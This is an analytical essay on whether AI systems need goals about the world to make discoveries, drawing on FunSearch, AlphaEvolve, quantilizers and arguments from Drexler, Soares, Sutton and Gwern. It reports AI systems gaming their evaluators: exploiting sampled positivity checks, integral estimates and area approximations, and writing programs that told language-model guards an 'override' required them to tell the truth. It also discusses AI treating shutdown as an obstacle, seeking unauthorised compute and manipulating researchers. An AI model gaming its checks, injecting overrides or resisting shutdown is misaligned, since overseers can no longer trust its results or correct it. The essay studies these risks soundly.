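*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Drexler's report on comprehensive AI services (CAIS) neglected foundation models, which developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. The essay's author had come away from the report picturing developers training a separate model from scratch for each task. AlphaEvolve instead runs on Gemini, a general-purpose model.

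The objection affects where a service's limits come from more than it affects the main claim. Drexler had already allowed for broad knowledge within a narrow service, and four years later he applied his framework to large language models in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. A translation system trained from scratch can only translate, but a foundation model can do many other things, so the limits on AlphaEvolve have to come from its prompts, its channel and its evaluator.

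Drexler accepts that people will want agents that plan and act in the world, and he does not claim that services are safe by nature. He calls for research on whether evolutionary pressures could produce strategic behaviour in systems that nobody designed as agents. That concern is relevant to scoring loops, which apply evolutionary pressure deliberately.

### Hubinger's account of STEM AI

A different design, which Hubinger calls *STEM AI*, limits what the model learns by training it purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would also use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to check that it considers nothing outside those problems. The main advantage is that the model would not learn about people, and without a detailed understanding of human behaviour it would be much less able to deceive anyone.

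By this standard, neither FunSearch nor AlphaEvolve is a STEM AI, because their language models learned from huge amounts of human writing. AlphaTensor comes closer, because it learned from a mathematical game instead of human text. But it handled only one kind of problem, and FunSearch's breadth comes from the human-written code that STEM AI is meant to avoid.

Hubinger himself thinks the best possible STEM AI would probably have goals that conflict with human interests, though training might never produce it. Restricting the model's subject matter is not quite enough, because the model could create another one that does consider the outside world. He suggests either preventing all goal-seeking computation inside the model or ensuring that any such computation optimizes only for the current step.

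STEM AI would also be of little use for making other AI systems safe, because that work requires understanding people. It could even make matters worse by producing technology for building powerful AI without a matching advance in controlling it. Still, Hubinger thinks that work on problems such as protein folding could bring very large economic benefits.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose *Scientist AI*, a system that learns about the world but does not act in it. They intend it partly to help researchers build even more capable AI safely, a task they consider particularly dangerous to give to agents.

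The proposal includes two measures for keeping the system from becoming an agent. The first is to make the training objective independent of the system's interactions with the real world. For example, a system might be rewarded for correctly forecasting whether a bank will fail. If customers read a forecast of failure and withdraw their money, the forecast may cause the failure it predicted. Training on such rewards could favour forecasts that influence events over those that only describe them.

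The other measure is to restrict the system to counterfactual questions, which ask what would happen in a hypothetical situation. In the bank example, people could ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. The forecast then has no influence in the situation it describes, so the system cannot become more accurate by affecting the outcome.

Scientist AI would answer a wider range of questions than FunSearch, which needs an evaluator for each problem. But a system that can answer any question about the world is harder to distinguish from an agent, a difficulty Hubinger raises for a related proposal. To answer "What is the best action for this company?", a model probably has to search through possible actions and compare their results, which is much of what an agent does. People could then take the action it recommends. A purely predictive system would have to refuse such questions, answer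 them without this kind of search, or have some other safeguard.

### Quantilizers and the best of n samples

While these designs limit a system's task or its knowledge, a *quantilizer* limits how strongly the system optimises. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that works on AI safety, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. She was addressing the problem that a score may leave out something people care about. For example, a system that maximises its stock market winnings might cause a crash because its score does not include crashes.

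A quantilizer starts from a probability distribution over actions, γ, that people already trust, such as the distribution of actions a person would take. It ranks the actions by expected utility, or how good it expects their results to be, then draws one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1 per cent of what a person might do, while a maximiser always takes the best-scoring action.

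Discarding the rest of the distribution makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as before. If P(a) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses action a, and c(a) is any cost that is never negative, then

Σ_a P(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ_a γ(a) · c(a).

The expected cost is at most 1/q times what it would be if the system drew from γ. This holds for every cost, so people do not have to identify the harm in advance. Taylor also proved that no method obeying the same limit for every cost achieves a higher expected utility.

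Suppose that one in a million programs from an imitation-trained model would damage files outside its task. With q = 0.01, the probability of choosing such a program is at most 100 times that, or 1 in 10,000. It reaches that level only if all the damaging programs score in the top 1 per cent. A maximiser would cause damage every time if the highest-scoring program were a damaging one.

Taking the best of n samples gives a similar guarantee. The best of 100 programs can be damaging only if at least one of the 100 is, and the probability of that is also at most 1 in 10,000. More generally, the expected harm from the best sample is at most n times the average harm from a single sample. The shift in the model's output also has a limit that depends on n. For the same limit on harm, the quantilizer gets slightly better results. With q = 0.01, its choice ranks on average at the 99.5th percentile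 of the model's output, while the best of 100 samples ranks at about the 99th.

Both methods depend on the starting distribution. If one in 100 of the model's programs were damaging, a limit of 100 times that rate would allow every program to be damaging. A model trained by imitation is a natural choice because it resembles the people it learned from, but some of those people wrote malicious code, and the model also makes mistakes they would not.

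The same inequality also limits discoveries, because it applies to any quantity that is never negative, including the chance of finding a record-setting program. If the model writes such a program once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it at most once in 10,000 choices. To make the discovery likely in a single choice, q must be close to one in a million, which raises the limit on harm to about a million times the original rate. MIRI accepts that avoiding extraordinary strategies reduces the benefits of AI as well as the risks.

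*When to use quantilization* concludes that quantilization works best when some fairly common actions are much better than the average one. Otherwise, under the essay's assumptions, plain imitation is usually preferable. Important discoveries tend to be rare in what people already do, so a quantilizer is poorly suited to finding them.

### Why repeated selection voids the guarantee

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve find rare good programs by selecting repeatedly, so the guarantee no longer holds. If each round keeps the best of n programs and the next round builds on it, the limit on expected cost is multiplied by n each round. After r rounds, the limit is n^r times the expected cost of making r successive changes without selection.

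Suppose a damaging program requires three unusual changes, and the model makes each one in 1 of 100 attempts. Without selection, three successive rewrites produce all three changes one time in a million. Now suppose each change raises the score and the system keeps the best of 100 programs in each of three rounds. The chance of finding the next change in a given round is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, so the system finds all three about 25 per cent of the time.

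The system has tested only 300 programs. If it had made three changes without selection, repeated this 300 times and kept the best result, the chance of damage would have been at most 0.03 per cent. Cumulative selection makes harmful combinations more likely in the same way as useful ones.

Within each round, the original guarantee still holds relative to what the model would write given that round's prompt. But after many rounds, the prompt contains programs unlike any a person would have written. People who trusted the model's response to ordinary code have less reason to trust its response to these programs.

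Taylor's own results point to the same weakness, since she showed that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes, a standard model of sequential decisions, and shows that computing the best policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. The paper presents this as a generalisation of an approach to repeated games that assumes independent costs. Costs in a scoring loop are unlikely to be independent, because each round starts from the programs that earlier rounds kept.

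Quantilizers cannot explain why FunSearch was safe to run, because it produced millions of programs over many rounds, and any limit of this kind would be far too loose to be useful. Its users were protected because the programs ran in a sandbox and people needed only the resulting set of points, which they could check separately. This protection does not depend on how rare the program is, so it does not weaken as the search improves. It is harder to arrange when people want to run the resulting code elsewhere, as in AlphaEvolve's engineering work.

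### How far the argument reaches

FunSearch is a counterexample to the claim that all novelty requires goals about the world, but it does not rule out that some kinds of discovery need such goals. Similarly, a microbe that lives without oxygen disproves the claim that all life needs oxygen, but it does not show that a horse could live without it.

The available counterexamples all come from problems with an automatic evaluator. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that requiring such an evaluator excludes tasks that need manual experiments. AlphaEvolve's results therefore provide little evidence about open-ended research, where critics of the argument expect goals to matter.

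The argument also concerns only what discovery requires. Systems that are good at discovery could still commonly have goals about the world, for example because training on long and varied tasks produces both the skill and the goals. Drexler thinks developers would have little reason to build risky self-improving agents once they had a full range of services, but that is a prediction about what people will find useful, and FunSearch's results cannot confirm it.

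If the model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in 2026 had no goals about the world, then even discoveries of that quality do not require such goals. But the second premise is not true of a reasoning model whose developers also used reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has published too little about the model to support the fourth premise. A system can solve a purely formal problem and still have goals about the world. FunSearch's discoveries are more modest, but its simple generator and narrow channel make it much easier to argue that no such goals were involved.

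## The case that wider discovery needs goals about the world

FunSearch's generator had a narrow task because people had already decided which function it should write and how to score the result. In most research, nobody has made these decisions in advance. Several writers on AI argue that a system able to make them and do the rest of the research would have goals about the world, whatever its developers intended.

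Their arguments support three different claims. Suppose researchers looking for a treatment can use either a system that only answers questions or an agent that plans and runs its own experiments. The *necessity claim* is that only the agent could find the treatment. The *efficiency claim* is that both could, but the agent would need less time, money or data. The *competition claim* is that companies will end up using the agent because they expect their rivals to.

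A single success by the question-answering system would refute the necessity claim for that disease, but it would not refute the efficiency or competition claims. People who refuse to build agents with goals about the world can accept slower progress if such goals only make discovery more efficient, but they must give up the discovery if the goals are necessary.

### Steering towards an outcome

In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI define wanting by behaviour. They count an AI as wanting something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes. They make no claim about its feelings.

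Soares makes the main argument in his 2023 essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Long projects in the real world keep running into unforeseen problems. A system that drifts towards a different target after each problem will rarely finish, so a system that does finish must keep returning to the same target. Soares uses "wanting" to mean this tendency to return to a target despite obstacles. He therefore considers wanting and success at long projects to be more or less the same fact, and he would find a system that succeeded without wanting contradictory, or at least extremely surprising.

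He borrows an illustration from Yudkowsky. Nobody says a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals, even if they knew nothing about how it worked.

The steering can lie outside the part of the system that acts. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post on an online alignment forum, one participant in a dialogue attributes the problem to the difficulty of searching for a powerful plan rather than to the AI that makes decisions. The problem would then arise even for an oracle, a system that only writes plans for people to carry out, because a plan that would cure a difficult disease has to deal with the obstacles whoever carries it out.

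FunSearch's generator writes one function and stops, so by itself it doesn't steer towards anything. But the whole loop keeps moving towards larger cap sets, from ten separate islands and even after many failed programs. By Soares's definition, the loop behaves as though it wants larger sets. On his view, FunSearch would be a modest example of goal-directed search, and harder discoveries would need more of it.

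That reading supports only part of the necessity claim. It suggests that discovery needs something to push towards a target, but the target in FunSearch was a mathematical quantity, and the loop showed no sign of a goal about the world. Soares treats chess similarly. A program that wins however its opponent plays is steering the board towards checkmate, which he counts as a limited kind of wanting, but it does nothing to stop someone from lifting the pieces off the table. To get from such a target to a goal about the world, the argument needs a further premise, that people can reach the harder results only with systems that handle surprises in the world.

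Yudkowsky and Soares are cautious about which discoveries require goals about the world. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they ask whether an AI could cure Alzheimer's disease without persistence, strategy and experiments, and they answer "Possibly." The disease might yield to a simple drug, and future systems might have better intuitions about drugs than people do. They think cancer is more likely to require a deep understanding of biology, but they are unsure. Ageing seems to them to require a persistent, strategic AI. They also doubt that any mind could match humanity's overall output in science and engineering without some persistence. Their claim is about a trend, so a passive system curing one disease would be only weak evidence against it.

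The argument also fits some tasks better than others. Someone running a clinical trial has to react when patients drop out or a supplier fails, but a person designing a molecule on a computer may meet no surprises, because the work is to find an object that meets a specification. Cap sets and multiplication schemes are designs in this sense. It is an open question how much of science consists of design problems, once people have stated them well.

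Soares adds that a system may pursue a different goal from the one its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people came to want good meals, warmth and friends, and later invented birth control. A system that had learned to overcome obstacles while pursuing the wrong goal might treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle. This is why he and Yudkowsky think the necessity claim would be such bad news if true.

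### Invention and looking ahead

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, connects the argument to invention in a review posted below Soares's essay. He points out that people praise an AI for finding solutions nobody had thought of and complain when it raises its score in ways nobody wanted, although both come from the same ability. For example, a system asked to shorten a hospital's waiting list might find a better timetable for operations, or that discouraging patients from joining it works just as well, while a system that only copied existing timetables would find neither.

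Open-ended invention also seems to require planning. There are no patient data on treatments that do not exist yet, so an inventor has to predict what each candidate would do and choose on that basis. FunSearch hardly needed to predict, because its evaluator could run every program and a bad one wasted at most some minutes of computing time. Researchers cannot try a million treatments on patients, and wherever trials are slow, expensive or dangerous, prediction has to replace much of the trial and error.

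A system that predicts a drug's effects is considering what people asked it to consider, so it does not yet have a goal about the world in the full sense. The concern is greater when the system plans the whole project. Such a plan may require laboratory access, funding and the system's own continued operation, and a system that chooses its outputs to secure these things is considering far more than the original question.

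Byrnes calls the link between long projects and wanting obvious, but he does not think it proves that disaster is inevitable. An AI could want both to finish a project and to act with integrity, and it could put integrity first when the two conflict. Its developers might also shape its desire to finish the project so that betraying people never looks attractive to it. Or people could avoid building AIs that complete long projects on their own, for instance by staying involved in every decision. In the first two cases, discovery could need goals about the world and still be safe, but developers would have to give the system the right goals, which is a different problem from doing without such goals.

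### Sutton on prediction and consequences

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of learning. He thinks having a goal is the essence of intelligence. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), he denies that predicting the next word is a goal: "It doesn't change the world." A model that predicts text doesn't influence the text it receives, and it learns what a person would say instead of what will happen.

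Sutton's deeper objection is that a language model in conversation gets no signal comparable to reward about whether its answer was right. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a system can act, see what follows and correct itself. He concludes that a language model cannot even have prior knowledge in the proper sense, because knowledge has to be about something the system can check.

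Patel replies that language models do correct themselves when solving mathematical problems, sometimes writing that an approach is wrong and starting again. He adds that models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which suggests that they can have the goal of getting a problem right. Sutton answers that mathematics is different from the empirical world. It is closer to ordinary planning, and a system can have the goal of finding a proof. The empirical world, he says, "has to be learned" from the consequences of actions.

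This exception helps reconcile Sutton's position with FunSearch, where the evaluator supplied the standard of better or worse that the generator lacked. His theory therefore predicts that an imitation-trained model can help with discoveries once something else separates good results from bad ones. It also implies that a formal score can be enough for this in mathematics but not in most other sciences.

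In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a later interview, Sutton and his former student Javed explain why they think letting a system learn in a simulator will not go far enough. Their *big world hypothesis* is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so every model of it is a rough approximation that needs constant correction. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objects that some self-driving car companies have trained their systems mainly in simulation. Javed replies that engineers had to build those simulators. He is sure that they then had to find and fix differences between the simulation and the real world several times, so people were learning from consequences on the system's behalf.

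The simulator that scored AlphaEvolve's scheduling rules for Google's data centres needs the same kind of support. If future workloads differed from the past records the simulator used, its scores would become misleading, and AlphaEvolve would keep optimising for them until somebody noticed.

Javed calls this human involvement a bottleneck, which is a claim about efficiency. Self-driving cars learned from simulators that people repaired, and this worked, though slowly. Sutton's remarks about standards come closer to arguing that goals are necessary, but they show only that a system needs some way to tell good results from bad, not a lasting preference about the state of the world. A system could learn from real consequences with no target except the accuracy of its next prediction. That might not remain its only target, since rewards for accuracy can also favour influencing the outcome, as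 in Bengio's example of the bank forecast.

### Gwern on tools and agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen gives the best-known argument for the efficiency and competition claims. He is answering a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who helped popularise the idea of a *tool AI*. Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, whereas an agent would go on to drive it. Since programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the action, Karnofsky expected them to have software do the calculation and leave the action to people.

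Gwern's economic objection is that people are slow. If they take up a fraction h of the time a process needs, and a machine does the rest s times faster than before, the process as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s).

The factor stays below 1/h however large s becomes. If human approval accounts for half the delay in a trading system, a faster machine can never make the whole system more than twice as fast. If approval accounts for a tenth of the delay, the limit is ten times. As the machine improves, human approval takes up a larger share of the delay that remains.

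He adds that human oversight can become less useful as well as slower. In advanced chess, where people play with help from programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

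His other objection is that agents will also be better at learning. A system that can choose its actions can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. For example, suppose a drug comes in 1,023 doses and works above some unknown threshold. Researchers who fix all their tests beforehand must try every dose to be sure of finding the threshold. If they choose each dose after seeing the previous result, always halving the remaining range, they need only ten tests.

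Gwern also gives a short proof that agents can do at least as well as tools. An agent can decline to act and behave like a tool, so it can match the tool when actions are useless and beat it when they help. The proof assumes, as he notes, that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. It also assumes that only performance matters, but someone worried about safety would distinguish between a system that could do harm but refrains and one that has no means of doing it.

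Gwern's examples show that choosing actions makes learning more efficient, but they don't show how much more a system would gain from caring about what happens after the task. In the drug example, choosing each test based on the last result is a kind of action, and it makes learning far more efficient, but a program of a few lines can do it. His list of useful actions even includes a neural network's choice of which part of an image to examine closely, and neither example requires a lasting goal about the world.

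He also concedes that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. The systems in this field support this. FunSearch's generator, for example, got its general skill from predicting a fixed collection of text and code, and the search then applied that skill to a particular problem. If most of the ability in future systems also comes from prediction, adding a fairly small amount of action may provide most of the benefit.

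The competition claim has the most direct evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that AI companies are openly trying to build agents because they appeal to customers and investors. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman predicted that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year. Yudkowsky and Soares add that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not anyone asked for an agent.

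However, companies may build agents for booking travel or writing software even if agents are no better at discovery. Google sells access to AlphaEvolve in the same market, and its output channel is still a block of code. Gwern expects regulation and fear of rare disasters to slow the move to agents in some fields. He claims that the pressure to move to agents will always exist, which is weaker than claiming that agents are necessary, because people can resist pressure.

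### The work that people did around the scoring loop

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also provide an argument for the necessity claim, because people did much of the work that looks goal-directed. They chose problems that other mathematicians cared about, decided to switch from cap sets to admissible sets, and recognised a symmetry worth imposing. No score measured any of this, and each decision depended on what would be useful outside the formal task.

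The evaluators needed the same kind of attention. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve was sometimes drawn towards stable but trivial solutions, and that designing an evaluator to avoid them was key to finding anything new. A trivial solution can score well, so someone has to recognise that it is worthless by comparing it with the reason for asking the question. Georgiev and colleagues also believe that the best results generally came from combining human expertise with the system's computing power. They suggest that letting AlphaEvolve choose its own settings would be a significant step towards more autonomy, but this is still far from letting it choose its own problems.

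Someone who accepts the necessity claim can therefore count these people as part of the discoverer. FunSearch would then show only that people can hand over a well-defined part of the work.

This is a fair description of the projects, but it does not show that wider discovery needs goals about the world. People have goals in everything they do, including work that can be done without them. Two hundred years ago, every long calculation was done by people who had their own reasons for doing it, and machines later did the same work without any such goals. Similarly, the people in these projects used judgement about the world to choose a problem, which shows one way of choosing it but leaves open whether there are others.

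### Research without an evaluator written in code

The claim that wider discovery needs goals about the world would gain support if systems without such goals did well wherever code could score their work and failed everywhere else. Some evidence fits this pattern. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve worked best when it could gradually improve a smooth score, and they judge that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. But in 2026 a model with no score to improve disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, so that limit applies to one kind of search and not to every system without goals about the world.

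Some newer systems, such as Google's AI co-mathematician, replace the code with a language model that acts as a judge. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) compares several others, including Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, in which groups of models propose hypotheses, criticise and rank them, and plan experiments. Sakana AI's AI Scientist goes from an idea to a finished machine learning paper and also reviews it.

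A judge that makes occasional mistakes is much less useful when good ideas are rare. Suppose that 10 ideas in 1,000 are sound, and that a model judging them accepts 90 per cent of the sound ones and 10 per cent of the rest. It will accept 9 sound ideas and 99 unsound ones, so about 8 per cent of the accepted ideas are sound. Requiring a second judge of the same quality to accept them too raises this to 45 per cent if the two make their mistakes independently. If they make the same mistakes, as two copies of one model might, the figure stays at 8 per cent.

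Li mainly asks how strong a claim each kind of check can support. A proof checker or a test program can establish that a candidate meets the stated constraints, but not that it explains anything about nature. If a group of models ranks a hypothesis highly and a few laboratory tests agree, people can claim that the hypothesis has support under those conditions, but not that they have found a treatment. An automated laboratory gets its results from physical experiments, but people there still have a lot of work to do in engineering, interpreting results and checking that they can be reproduced. Li's comparison is conceptual and includes no new experiments, but it suggests that discovery outside mathematics is limited by a shortage of reliable, independent checks, which a system would need whether or not it had goals.

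*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with an OpenAI model ended similarly.

Supporters of the necessity claim can point out that the agents managed the part with clear standards and failed at the part that required judging what would count as a worthwhile answer. But the agents could already plan and carry out long pieces of work, so they must have lacked something else. They may have needed lasting goals, better scientific taste, or more knowledge of the field, and two cases are not enough to tell which. The studies are better evidence that current agents fall short in open-ended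 research than that goals about the world would fix this.

### Whether people can keep the goals

The most practical reply to the claim that goals about the world are necessary is that people can keep doing the work that requires them. People would choose the questions, approve the experiments and interpret the results, and systems without such goals would do the rest. Soares, Sutton and Gwern don't show that this is impossible, and Byrnes lists it as an alternative.

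Gwern's formula implies that if human judgement takes up a tenth of a research project, automating everything else can speed the project up at most tenfold. That limit may be quite acceptable in mathematics, where AlphaEvolve's problems took little time to set up. It would be harder to accept in a field where a rival's agents were working a hundred times faster. People would also have to remain competent judges, and the history of advanced chess suggests this gets harder as the machines improve. The reply therefore answers the necessity claim by partly conceding the efficiency claim, and competition then determines whether anyone is willing to accept the slower pace.

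Machines might also take over the choice of problems without acquiring goals. A model could predict which open questions experts would consider important, just as it predicts other human judgements. Georgiev and colleagues have already used an automated literature search to find a suitable problem. But past judgements are a poor guide to questions nobody has thought to ask, and the most original research often starts with such questions.

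Scoring problems by how useful their solutions later turn out to be would address that weakness, but such a score depends on what happens in the world. It can also reward a system for influencing researchers. If many researchers work on the questions a system recommends, those questions will produce more papers and citations, and the system will appear to have chosen well. A system trained on this score could learn to recommend whatever questions it can make popular.

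Another reply is that a model can pursue a mathematical result with long and determined effort without having goals about the world. It may work on a proof for weeks, abandoning failed approaches and returning each time to the theorem. In Soares's sense it wants the proof, but it need not have a goal about whether anyone reads the proof or whether the computer stays on after the task ends. Sutton's exception for mathematics also supports this distinction.

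The chess program is reassuring because it knows only the board and can only make moves. A language model knows a great deal about computers, companies and people, and developers increasingly let it use other software. Strong pressure to succeed at a formal task could then favour methods outside the task. The comparison with chess is therefore convincing for a system with few ways to act, but becomes less convincing as the system gains more of them.

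### An observation that would decide between the sides

Research tasks can be ordered by how much they involve the world. Proving a theorem does not require a model of the world. Finding patterns in data that others collected does, but it requires no influence over events. Designing an experiment means choosing a set-up based on the results it will cause, and running a research programme also means obtaining money, equipment and cooperation. The two sides agree fairly well about proving theorems and disagree most about running research programmes.

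A decisive test would give the same broad scientific question to two systems built from the same model, with no evaluator, skeleton or expert hints. One would be an agent trained on the outcomes of long projects. The other would be a set of bounded services that propose questions, design experiments and interpret data, each of which stops when it has answered. Specialists would judge whether the results were new and worth having, without knowing which system had produced them.

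The experimenters would also have to measure goals separately from success. By Soares's definition, a system that overcomes every obstacle to a discovery wants that discovery, so no success could count as evidence against his view. The informative obstacles are those unrelated to the research question. For example, the experimenters could announce that they will replace the system once the project ends, and see whether its work changes. They could also leave it a way to obtain unauthorised computing time, and see whether it does so.

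If the bounded services made discoveries that the specialists accepted, and showed no tendency to pursue such opportunities, the necessity claim would be false for that kind of research. The efficiency claim would still have support if the agent were much cheaper or faster. The necessity claim would gain the evidence it now lacks if only the agent succeeded, even when the services had many times its budget, and if training away its goals about the world also removed its ability to make discoveries.

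## Whether a narrow score keeps a system's behaviour narrow

Both sides of the dispute about goals can agree that the size of a cap set is a narrow target. One side expects a system pursuing such a target to have no effects outside the task, while the other expects a capable enough system to use whatever raises the score, including things its designers never meant it to touch.

Much of the evidence comes from evaluator exploitation, which the wider literature calls reward hacking. AlphaEvolve provides several well-described examples.

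### A condition checked only at some points

Suppose a problem asks for a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is positive everywhere and has the lowest possible average. No valid function can have an average below 0. The evaluator computes the average exactly, but it tests whether the function is positive only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Now consider

f(x) = 0.1 − A · sin²(10πx).

At all 11 test points the sine is zero, so f equals 0.1 for any A. Halfway between them f equals 0.1 − A, and the average over the interval is 0.1 − A/2. With A = 0.05, the function is positive everywhere and its average is 0.075. With A = 1, it falls to −0.9 between the test points and its average is −0.4, which should be impossible. With A = 10, the average is −4.9. The evaluator accepts all three functions and gives the last one the best score.

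The function becomes invalid when A reaches 0.1, but the score does not show this. A scoring loop can therefore move from valid functions to invalid ones in small steps that each look like ordinary progress.

Georgiev and colleagues saw something similar in the first problem they tried. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and their evaluator estimated the necessary integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up finding a highly irregular function that exploited the estimates to get an impossibly high score.

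In another case, AlphaEvolve searched for networks with the smallest possible share of triangles for a given share of possible edges. It proposed 100 networks at a time, each plotted as a point. The researchers joined the points with straight lines and gave higher scores for a smaller area underneath. But the true curve bulges upwards in places, and a straight line between two points on such a bulge runs below it. AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

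The researchers noticed the mistake quickly because mathematicians already knew the true curve, and AlphaEvolve's area was smaller than the area under that curve. In an open problem, they would have had no known answer to check against, and could have mistaken a modest false improvement for a record.

### Why more search finds more faults

If one proposal in 100,000 happens to exploit a fault, a person who tries 100 proposals has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the exploit, while a loop that tries a million will almost certainly find it. The loop is also likely to keep the exploit, because it can score higher than any valid answer. Later prompts contain the exploit, and the generator produces variations on it. Cumulative selection can also build an exploit gradually, as in the example with A.

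Choosing the program with the highest score can mislead people even when the evaluator has no flaw a program could exploit. If 1,000 equally good programs receive scores with a random error of about two points, the highest scorer will appear about 6.5 points better than it is. With a million programs, the overestimate is nearly ten points.

Gideoni and colleagues observed this effect when they compared automated ways of designing scaffolds (sequences of language-model calls) for answering competition mathematics questions. The search methods picked their best-scoring scaffolds after only three evaluations each. When the researchers evaluated the chosen scaffolds ten times, accuracy fell for every automated method. On separate test questions, these scaffolds did worse than a simple majority vote among several answers.

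A better generator finds valid answers more efficiently, but it can also find exploits more efficiently. An evaluator that gave reliable results in a short run with a weak model may not remain reliable in a long run with a strong one.

### Exact checks and formal proofs

Evaluators in mathematics are unusually hard to exploit because they can often check answers exactly. FunSearch's evaluator checked cap sets this way, so there were no gaps between tests for a program to use.

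For continuous problems, the evaluator can use a proven limit on how fast a function changes. If the slope never exceeds L in magnitude and the test points are a distance h apart, the function can fall by at most Lh/2 between a test point and the nearest midpoint. Requiring a value above Lh/2 at every test point therefore guarantees that the function is positive everywhere between them.

In the example, the steepest slope is 10πA and h is 0.1, so the function must exceed about 1.57A at the test points. Its value there is 0.1, so the evaluator accepts A = 0.05 and rejects A = 1. It also rejects A = 0.09, although that function is positive everywhere. A grid 100 times finer would accept it but would need more computation.

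Georgiev and colleagues fixed the network problem with a limit of this kind. They replaced the straight lines with lines that provably never run below the true curve, and AlphaEvolve then converged on the correct answer.

Rounding errors need a different remedy. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0 instead of 1. Georgiev and colleagues wrote two evaluators for the uncertainty inequality. One used ordinary arithmetic and was fast, but they describe it as leaky. The other used exact fractions, which made it slower but more reliable.

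A careful evaluator can rule out invalid solutions, as in the moving sofa problem, where the goal is to find the largest shape that can pass through a corridor with corners. If the evaluator checked the shape only at separate moments, parts of it could pass through a wall in between. In the three-dimensional version, the researchers counted only the parts that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. They estimated the volume of AlphaEvolve's best sofa at 1.84 but could guarantee only 1.81, which was still larger than their estimate of about 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates.

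A proof assistant can also check a general claim, such as a formula for the size of a construction. Georgiev and colleagues did this for one Kakeya construction in three dimensions, using AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, to turn an informal proof into Lean. The proof in four dimensions was too difficult for AlphaProof. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes the same two options for mathematical discovery with AI: a proof that a computer can check without human involvement, or an expert who certifies the result.

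Even when a scorer checks answers exactly, people have to decide what it checks. In a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaEvolve had to cover an n × n grid with as few rectangles as possible while leaving one cell uncovered in each row and column. The prompt asked for a method that worked for every n. The evaluator scored answers correctly, but the researchers used it only for values of n that were perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best solution for all perfect squares, but its results for other values of n were inconsistent.

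### Language models inside the score

Exact checks are unavailable when part of the score comes from another language model. Georgiev and colleagues scored programs this way in two experiments. Evaluating a single program took dozens or hundreds of model calls, so they used very cheap models.

In the first experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote programs to identify a hidden mathematical function. A program could pay to learn the function's value at a point, or pay more to question a language model that knew the function and had been told not to reveal it. The model sometimes revealed it by accident, for example by restating the function before discussing whether it was periodic. The best programs soon specialised in causing these slips. The researchers then restricted the model to answering yes or no, which removed the exploit, but many of its answers to harder questions were wrong.

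The second experiment was a logic puzzle with three guards in front of three doors, which hid prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and the third told the truth only about the prize behind one particular door. AlphaEvolve's program could ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that would always win $110 against perfect guards, but it earned only $83 on average because the cheap models playing the guards answered some of the questions wrongly.

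AlphaEvolve first reworded the questions to make them clearer, which raised the average to $94. The generator then proposed a different approach: "we attack the framework of the simulation itself." Its next programs told the guards that there had been a system error, or that an override had suspended their roles and they must now tell the truth. The last version earned the full $110 every time.

This differs from the exploit with the irregular functions, which selection could have found without any understanding of numerical integration. Here, the generator identified the guards as language models following instructions and used a known way to override such instructions. The programs still stayed within their channel, since they were allowed to send a guard any question. But sending a similar message to a company's customer service system would be an attempt to manipulate something in the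 outside world.

### Sakana AI's reported speed-ups

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write faster *kernels*, the small programs that do the heavy computation on graphics chips. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. It also reports that a reader on Twitter examined some of the kernels and found they were bogus.

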